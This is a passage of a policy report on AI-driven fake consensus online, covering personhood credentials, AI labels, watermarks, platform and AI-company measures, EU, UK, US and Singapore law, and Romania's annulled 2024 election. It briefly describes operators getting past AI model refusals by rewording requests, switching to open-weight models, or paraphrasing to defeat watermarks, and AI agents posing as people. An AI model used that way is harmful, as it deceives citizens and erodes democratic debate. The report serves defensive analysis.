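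Idena participants could earn $2 to $14 every one to three weeks. If renting a credential for a political forum cost the same, 400 accounts would cost $800 to $5,600 per period, compared with a single payment of $104 for US phone codes. Personhood checks could therefore make a false majority much more expensive, even if some people rent out their credentials. The comparison is rough because Idena's members joined partly for the money, and people might charge more or less for a credential used in political debate.

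Regular checks make renting out a credential more work, since the real owner has to keep taking part. A site can also ban a person's tag after abuse, so a rented credential may work there only once. But if hundreds of people willingly lend their accounts, every credential is genuine. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the guarantees apply only if people can't resell, share or automate the credentials.

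### Exclusion and control

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may find it particularly hard to get or keep a credential based on such a document. A platform could make verification optional and rank verified accounts higher, but then readers might dismiss unverified ones. A dissident who fears that the government could trace a credential might stay unverified even if tracing is mathematically impossible.

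Control over issuing credentials is a separate danger. A hostile government could deny them to its critics. An issuer could also secretly give itself extra credentials, which is especially worrying because governments run many influence operations. A state that ran the only credential system could issue credentials to 400 fake citizens. Having several issuers reduces the harm when one refuses someone, but a dishonest issuer can still create fake people until sites stop accepting its credentials.

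The largest existing system is World, which scans people's irises and was co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. World says it has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a platform that required World verification would exclude almost everyone.

Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer, because each country already checks that its identity records are unique. A person would show their record to one issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend on websites. This would limit accounts only if the wallet restricted each person to one pseudonym with the issuer, which wallets don't yet do. The tokens also don't include a lasting identifier for each site, so a forum couldn't recognise someone it had banned.

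### Labels and common control

Labelling AI-written messages, a popular proposal, seems to do little to reduce their influence. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

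The messages moved support for the policies by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were, how accurate participants judged them to be, or how willing participants were to share them.

The researchers deliberately chose less polarising issues. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, adds that they collected the data in 2024 and used factual, logical messages, which may have protected the messages from scepticism. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. A label might weaken a crude or emotional message more, but the study is good evidence that a reasonable argument can still persuade people when it is labelled as AI-generated.

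That result has little bearing on a false majority. An AI label describes who wrote a message, but readers of a busy thread need to know how many independent people are speaking. Forty labelled posts could come from forty neighbours who used a chatbot to tidy their grammar, while a single troll farm could write forty posts that carry no label.

Platforms could address the deception directly by disclosing when one operator controls many accounts. If a platform showed that one operator ran the 400 accounts on the forum, readers could count them as a single voice, and the visible share in favour would fall from 50% to 30% (301 out of 1,001). No published experiment appears to have tested whether readers would make that correction. The platform would also have to find the network first, and a false accusation would discredit real people who happen to agree. Schroeder and colleagues want companies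 to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated behaviour, and to have a way to deal with mistakes.

### Watermarks, provenance and notes

A text watermark slightly changes a model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that software can detect. The company that runs the model has to cooperate, and anyone who downloads a model may be able to delete the watermarking code. Paraphrasing with another model can also weaken the pattern.

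Provenance records document where a file came from. For example, some camera apps attach a cryptographic signature showing that a photo has not been altered since it was taken. These records help against fabricated videos, but neither they nor watermarks reveal who controls an account, so 400 fake accounts can still share a genuine photo.

Crowd-sourced notes let users add context to a misleading post, and platforms typically publish a note only if people who usually disagree both rate it helpful. A note can correct a false claim about a vote count but rarely corrects the impression that everyone believes the claim. Operators of coordinated agents could also have them pose as people on both sides and rate the same note helpful. X has required Community Notes contributors to have a unique phone number, but at the Cambridge prices a number costs little.

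### Platform policies in 2025 and 2026

Reddit has gone furthest in distinguishing people from software. On 31 March 2026 it began putting an "App" label on the profiles of automated accounts it knows about. If an unlabelled account shows signs of automation, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it. According to Slashdot, one of those signs is how quickly the account writes. Reddit later clarified its rules to explicitly ban using scripts or AI agents to create accounts.

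Reddit rarely asks accounts to verify that a human runs them, and for now its checks rely on methods such as Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Using one suggests that someone has a device, but not that they have only one account. An operator with a few employees and a box of phones might pass many checks. Reddit is considering World ID and other services that could provide stronger evidence.

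Reddit doesn't prohibit AI-written posts, though individual communities may. This seems sensible, because a rule against false majorities should address how many independent people are behind the posts, not whether they used AI to write them.

Meta reduced some of its enforcement. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace its US fact-checking programme with Community Notes and focus its automated systems on the most serious violations. These changes concerned content, and the company kept its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, though in the narrower form described earlier.

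Meta also cut its reports on influence operations and enforcement from four a year to two in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta says it wanted to match the schedule of reports required by the EU. Unless it announces a case separately, the public may not hear about a network it removes in September until after a November election.

Porcelli cites Meta's estimates that duplicate accounts make up about 10% of its monthly active users and false accounts about 4%. Many duplicates probably belong to ordinary people with a second profile, so a strict limit of one account per person would affect far more people than just propagandists.

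X added country labels and removed the network of 200,000 accounts mentioned earlier. TikTok introduced Footnotes, its version of crowd-sourced notes, in the United States in 2025. Footnotes and YouTube's payment rule may discourage false or mass-produced content, but neither limits how many accounts an operator can hold. A TikTok verification cost an average of $0.11 in the Cambridge data.

### What AI companies can do

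An AI company can train its models to refuse requests for covert propaganda. Refusals work best when the request reveals its purpose, but an operator can reword the request, as the one behind the Malaysian platform did, or go ahead without the model, as the campaigners against Sanae Takaichi did. A much stricter model would also refuse campaign volunteers who want ten versions of an honest leaflet.

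Companies can also ban accounts, but an operator can limit the damage from any one ban by spreading work across many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did. Personhood credentials might also help by letting a company ban a person without learning their name.

For an AI company, sharing information with platforms may be more valuable than banning the operator. A platform that sees differently worded tweets on six accounts, as in "Fish Food", may have little reason to connect them, but the ChatGPT prompt that produced them is direct evidence of a common source. An operator can weaken this evidence by rewriting the text with another model before posting it. Platforms would still have to investigate each account, since a real user might copy a propagandist's words.

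An AI company's safeguards cover only the models it runs. They don't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which ran the most autonomous of the campaigns reported in 2026. Safeguards on commercial models can inconvenience operators and expose careless ones, but a determined operator can avoid them entirely by switching to an open-weight model. The operator still needs accounts, which platforms can restrict.

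### Defensive agents and personal warnings

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that clearly labelled AI agents could defend against swarms by correcting false claims and warning communities that an operator has targeted them. They call this perhaps the most dangerous countermeasure, because a government could use it to suppress dissent. They would allow it only in response to a verified manipulation campaign, with independent oversight and public criteria.

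Trying to outnumber hostile agents with defensive ones isn't sensible either. On the forum with 1,000 people and 400 hostile agents, it would take about 933 defensive agents to bring the visible share in favour down from 50% to its true value of 30%. Humans would then be only 43% of the participants. If readers ignored the defensive agents because of their labels, apparent support would still be 50%. Defensive agents could still provide useful facts, such as how a county checks its ballots.

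An alternative is a warning tool, which Schroeder and colleagues call an "AI shield". It would score posts for signs of a swarm, and each user could choose to label, downrank or hide the suspicious ones. Running it on the user's device would protect privacy and avoid giving one company control over what everyone sees.

Such a tool could label real people by mistake when its detector is wrong, so a user who hid every labelled account might underestimate how many of her neighbours hold a view she dislikes. Operators could also falsely report opponents to get them labelled. Even accurate warnings might not help much, since most forewarnings worked poorly against forged comments. Hiding the posts could work better than labelling them, because readers can't be swayed by comments they don't see.

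## What laws and public bodies can do

Platforms and AI companies can drop voluntary measures whenever they become inconvenient. A law can make some of these measures compulsory, punish operators and give outsiders a right to see evidence.

Such laws face three problems. The authorities have to identify an operator before they can punish it, a step investigators call attribution. Many operators work from countries that would never hand them over. Others are citizens taking part in their own country's politics, and in most democracies a citizen may lawfully say that an election was stolen even if it wasn't.

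| Law | Acts mainly on | Applies since |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | Operators | July 2019 |
| UK foreign interference offence | Operators | December 2023 |
| EU political advertising regulation | Sponsors and advertising companies | October 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms | August 2023 for the first very large ones |
| UK Online Safety Act, illegal content duties | Platforms | March 2025 |
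| Singapore's foreign interference act, online provisions | Operators and platforms | July 2022 |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | AI providers and users | February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, transparency rules | AI providers and users | August 2026 |

### Punishing the deceiver

Britain's National Security Act 2023 makes foreign interference a crime with a maximum sentence of 14 years. In outline, prosecutors have to prove that a person

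- did something the Act prohibits, such as misrepresenting who they are
- did it for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knew this or should have known it
- intended, or was reckless about, an effect such as interfering with how people take part in politics.

Under the Act, presenting true information misleadingly can amount to a misrepresentation. The offence therefore deals with a false majority better than a ban on false claims would. Someone who ran 400 accounts as invented Yorkshire voters for a foreign ministry could be guilty even if every post was accurate.

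Proving the link to a foreign power is the hard part. Anthropic, for example, could not identify the customers behind the French agency LKM's fake newsrooms. If a customer were domestic and had no foreign backing, the offence would not apply.

The Act covers conduct outside Britain, but a suspect can be convicted only if the police can arrest them. In 2018, a US grand jury charged 13 Russians and three companies over the Internet Research Agency's work. None of the 13 has stood trial, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the case against the only company that had contested it in court. The indictment still made detailed evidence public. American authorities can also act against an operation's online infrastructure. In July 2024, the Justice Department seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts that it linked to a Russian bot farm, which used AI software to create personas.

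California's law applies to bots no matter who runs them, but places no duty on platforms. It forbids using an undisclosed bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. An agent that posed as a retired nurse and lied to neighbours about a candidate would have to disclose that it was a bot. If the same agent claimed after the election that nobody in town accepted the count, there might be no vote left to influence, so the law could fail to cover an attack on the norm of accepting results. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, which excludes a fake account whose owner pastes in text from a chatbot.

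The narrow wording reflects the First Amendment. In 1995, the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, and in 2012 it held that a false statement does not lose protection merely because it is false. A general ban on invented names or political lies would probably be struck down too. An American who secretly runs forty accounts for a cause she believes in is therefore hard to punish unless she breaks another law, such as one on fraud or campaign finance. The Court confirmed in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but it recognised in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda.

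The EU's political advertising regulation targets paid messages. Political advertisements must carry a label and name the sponsor, and companies may not sell them to sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in response. The regulation covers paid influencers and could cover an agency that a party pays to run fake accounts, but it exempts people's own unpaid opinions. The disclosure rules work only if sponsors identify themselves truthfully or are caught when they don't.

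### Putting duties on platforms

A platform is easier to regulate than an operator because it is a known company with revenue to pay a fine. It also holds the login records that can link accounts to each other.

The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Each year they must assess the systemic risks of their service, including risks to elections and civic debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, this duty covers coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

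A regulator can enforce these duties without proving who ran a network, where the operator lives or whether any post was illegal. If 400 agents took over political threads because a platform never checked for mass registration, the platform's failure to check would be the breach. This largely avoids the three problems, but the regulator must then decide how much prevention is enough, which is a vaguer question.

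In December 2025, the Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA, €120 million, on X. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches, which concerned a paid blue checkmark that deceived users, an unreliable advertising archive, and researchers' access to data. The checkmark finding matters for false majorities because a badge that anyone can buy makes an invented person look verified.

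Other cases deal with problems related to political manipulation, but not with political manipulation itself. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to put measures in place against fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests verifying advertisers, which would also make it harder for propagandists to buy advertisements under invented names. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a feed that can draw users down "rabbit holes". A separate case, which began with Romania, covers TikTok's handling of election manipulation.

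Britain's Online Safety Act lists foreign interference as a priority offence, so platforms must assess the risk of such content, take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

A platform can act on a post without a conviction if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present. For a bot, the Act requires the platform to consider the intentions of whoever may be assumed to control it. This is sensible for AI agents, which have no criminal intent of their own. But the platform must still infer a link to a foreign power, and a network of articulate accounts with no known owner offers little evidence of one. The duty doesn't cover domestic networks.

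Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 lets the home affairs minister order platforms to block accounts in the country on suspicion that someone is using them covertly for a foreign principal. The government first used this power in July 2024, when it ordered five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. The accounts had posted more than 120 videos and other items between mid-April and 10 May, many of them alleging that a foreign actor had chosen Singapore's new prime minister.

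The order came about ten weeks after the last of those posts, much faster than any DSA case, and it worked without an arrest abroad. But suspicion is an easy test to meet. Appeals go to a tribunal, and the ordinary courts can review little beyond procedure. The Act is not meant for citizens who express their own views, but a local activist who works with a foreign group has reason to worry about how the minister will apply it.

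### Rules for AI providers and users

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the system also materially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

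The 400 agents on the forum clearly use deception. It would be much harder to show that they changed any particular person's decision, or that someone who stopped defending a vote count suffered significant harm. Each reader may lose very little even if the community loses a norm. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's national security exemption applies to this ban, so the ban might not cover a covert operation by a member state's own intelligence service.

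Article 50 of the Act, which contains the transparency rules, is a better fit. It has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

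Providers must design any AI system that interacts directly with people to tell them it is AI, unless this is obvious. In July, the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines that include bots on social networks as an example. Under these guidelines, an AI agent should also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. If every agent did this, synthetic consensus would be nearly impossible, because readers could see that the nurse and the mechanic accounts had the same owner. An ordinary AI label, which does little to change minds, wouldn't show this. But the guidelines are not binding (Paul, Weiss, *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*).

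Honest companies are the most likely to comply with the Act's duty to disclose. The Act covers open-source AI systems, but not a downloadable model that is only a component. An operator who builds agents around such a model may therefore count as their provider, and the duty to disclose would then fall on the person who wants to deceive. The Act also applies to users abroad who foresee that their output will reach the EU, but European authorities cannot easily collect fines in Tehran or St Petersburg.

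Organisations that use AI to publish text on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check doesn't count as review. The committee that approved material for the exiled Iranian opposition's network might have met the review condition, but an operator who hides behind invented journalists would struggle to meet the condition on editorial responsibility. Purely personal use is also exempt, so an amateur partisan has no duty to label what she posts on social media, even if it is a deepfake.

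It is also uncertain whether the rules cover agents that never write anything. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act*, written before the final guidelines, argued that Article 50 likely requires labels on agents' actions in a browser, because people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion. The final guidelines define an interaction as a two-way exchange that is conversational or responsive in character, and a like on its own hardly fits that definition. Four hundred agents that only pressed "like" might therefore not have to disclose anything under that rule, though a large platform would still have to consider them in its DSA risk assessment.

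National authorities will do most of the enforcement. For AI built into a very large platform, such as X's chatbot Grok, the Commission has enforcement power and starts from the platform's DSA risk assessment.

### The right to see evidence

The DSA lets eligible outside researchers get public data, such as posts and like counts, directly from very large platforms. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data to study systemic risks.

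The case against X shows how slowly a legal right can become usable. The Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping public data. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit measures, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan, so researchers may wait until January 2027, more than three years after the case began.

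TikTok avoided a fine over its advertising archive by making binding commitments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes such archives as critical for detecting coordinated information operations. But the archives contain only advertisements, and a false majority consists mostly of ordinary posts and comments.

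The Commission presumes that the evidence it collects should stay confidential, according to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026). The public first saw the X decision in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it as proof of "secret censorship". MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission officially published all 181 pages in May.

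In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) see the committee's release as part of a years-long campaign to present all EU digital regulation as censorship. This decision concerns a misleading badge, an advertising archive and data access, so the label fits it badly. The Commission made the accusation easier to make by leaving its opponents to publish the document.

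### Public monitoring units

Governments can also investigate for themselves, using intelligence unavailable to researchers. In October 2024, a fake video appeared to show someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania. American agencies publicly attributed it to Russian actors about a day later.

The United States has since closed or cut most of the units that did this work. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda abroad, shut in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend it, and its smaller successor closed the following April. In February 2025, the attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other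 parts of her office.

Officials justified several of these cuts by saying that the government had used such work to censor Americans. Some of the units had passed information about suspicious accounts to platforms, and a company may find it hard to ignore a tip from the FBI. The concern is legitimate, but it supports limiting what officials may ask of platforms rather than closing the units, which also ends their public warnings. Before the 2026 midterms, some of what voters learned about foreign operations came from anonymous people familiar with US intelligence.

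France has kept Viginum, the unit its government set up in 2021. Viginum works from publicly accessible content, looks only for foreign interference and publishes technical reports that outsiders can check. These limits protect French citizens from a government that might use the unit to investigate its critics. They also mean that Viginum does not investigate purely domestic networks.

### Romania's annulled election

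Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian, far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote. Most polls had put him in single digits, and he had declared no campaign spending. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December but annulled the whole election four days later, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had begun to vote.

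In between, the president had declassified intelligence notes. According to the domestic intelligence service, about 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 dated from 2016 and had barely posted before those two weeks. One businessman had allegedly paid about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted the candidate. The foreign intelligence service described Romania as a priority target for Russia. The notes were reasonable evidence of coordination and hidden money, but they contained no public proof that Moscow had directed the campaign. The court's ruling mentioned the use of artificial intelligence, though the notes mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers.

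The notes also did not show how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of third place. If the campaign won him votes only from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to supply about a sixth of his 2.1 million votes to get him into the runoff. Second and third place were only about 2,700 votes apart, so a tiny effect on the other candidates' votes could have changed who faced him. Nobody has been able to establish whether the campaign had either effect.

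Later findings complicated the account. In December 2024, the investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a member of the governing coalition, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said its campaign had been hijacked. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general accused Russia of a wide disinformation effort while announcing charges against Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order.

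The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. It said such rulings should state the violations and the evidence precisely, and noted that it is hard to prove online campaigning affected a result.

The EU's investigation has moved slowly. In December 2024, the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on election risks (JURIST, *European Commission orders TikTok to retain information following controversial Romanian election*, 2024), and then opened formal proceedings. It is investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop coordinated or automated manipulation of its recommendations, and how it handled political advertising (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*). The Commission relied on both the declassified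 notes and TikTok's internal documents and risk assessments (The Diplomat Bucharest, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks*, 2024).

Almost 22 months later, in October 2026, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). The Constitutional Court had annulled the election only 12 days after the first round, in time but on thin evidence. The Commission has the power to obtain better evidence but has yet to reach a conclusion. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy" in Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

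The investigation had some effect even without a ruling. TikTok took steps to detect and label political accounts better, and announced a team of 120 experts for the Romanian elections. But the focus on one company may be too narrow. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* cites work by the research group CheckFirst, which found similar coordinated campaigns on Meta's platforms.

The damage the annulment did to trust is hard to measure, because Romanians already had little confidence in their institutions and the authorities later barred Georgescu from the rerun. The available evidence is mixed. The nationalist George Simion won 41% in the first round of May 2025, while he and Georgescu together had won 37% in November, so the annulment did not shrink the nationalist vote. Turnout in the runoff was about 65%, well above the 53% in the annulled first round, so voters had not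 given up on elections.

The clearest damage was to the norm that losing candidates accept the result. Simion lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan and conceded. Within days, he asked the Constitutional Court to annul that election too, citing foreign interference, and the judges unanimously refused. Once a court has annulled one election over an influence campaign, losing candidates have some precedent for requesting another annulment. An operator who wanted Romanians to doubt their elections might have gained more from the annulment than from Georgescu's votes.

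### An observatory and its dangers

Schroeder and colleagues propose a UN-backed AI Influence Observatory in the preprint of their *Science* article. Platforms and AI companies would send the observatory anonymised signs of coordination, and civil-society groups would add their own reports. It would issue quick advisories that rank each incident by how certain its origin is and how much civic harm it could do, and keep a public database of verified operations. Its board would include rotating delegates from member states, independent technologists, data engineers and civil-society watchdogs.

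Such a body could have helped Romania by issuing a public advisory in the last week of November, with a stated level of confidence. Judges and voters would then have had something better than intelligence notes that no outsider could test. Combining data from several companies would also help with attribution, since AI companies see prompts and platforms see accounts. The observatory could not arrest operators abroad, but it could still warn the public about them. It could also describe coordination among domestic accounts without declaring anyone's opinion illegal.

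The data would have to come from companies that have just resisted giving researchers much less, and operators who run models on their own computers would send no signals. Detectors also flag real movements by mistake, and an error would do more damage if it came from the UN. A smaller version might be easier to start. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues suggest that regional bodies such as the African Union, which already observe elections, could run early-warning networks. The EU is preparing its own protocol for major manipulation incidents under the DSA.

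The most serious objection is that governments run many of the operations that such bodies would investigate. In Ethiopia, the state has organised a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and used the language of fact-checking in its own messages. Such a government could use a seat on the observatory's board to have a protest movement classified as a foreign swarm. It could also use that label to justify arrests at home. Identity checks carry a similar risk, because opponents of the Egyptian government have relied on accounts without personal details to avoid retaliation.

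Schroeder and colleagues ask for democratic mandates, independent audits and legal protection against unmasking speakers. These are good conditions, but a government that has already captured its courts can ignore them. A monitoring body is therefore safer if it publishes evidence and leaves any decision to block or punish to someone else. The evidence should be detailed enough for the accused to contest it. Member states should have no veto over what the body publishes, because governments on its board could otherwise block reports on their own operations.
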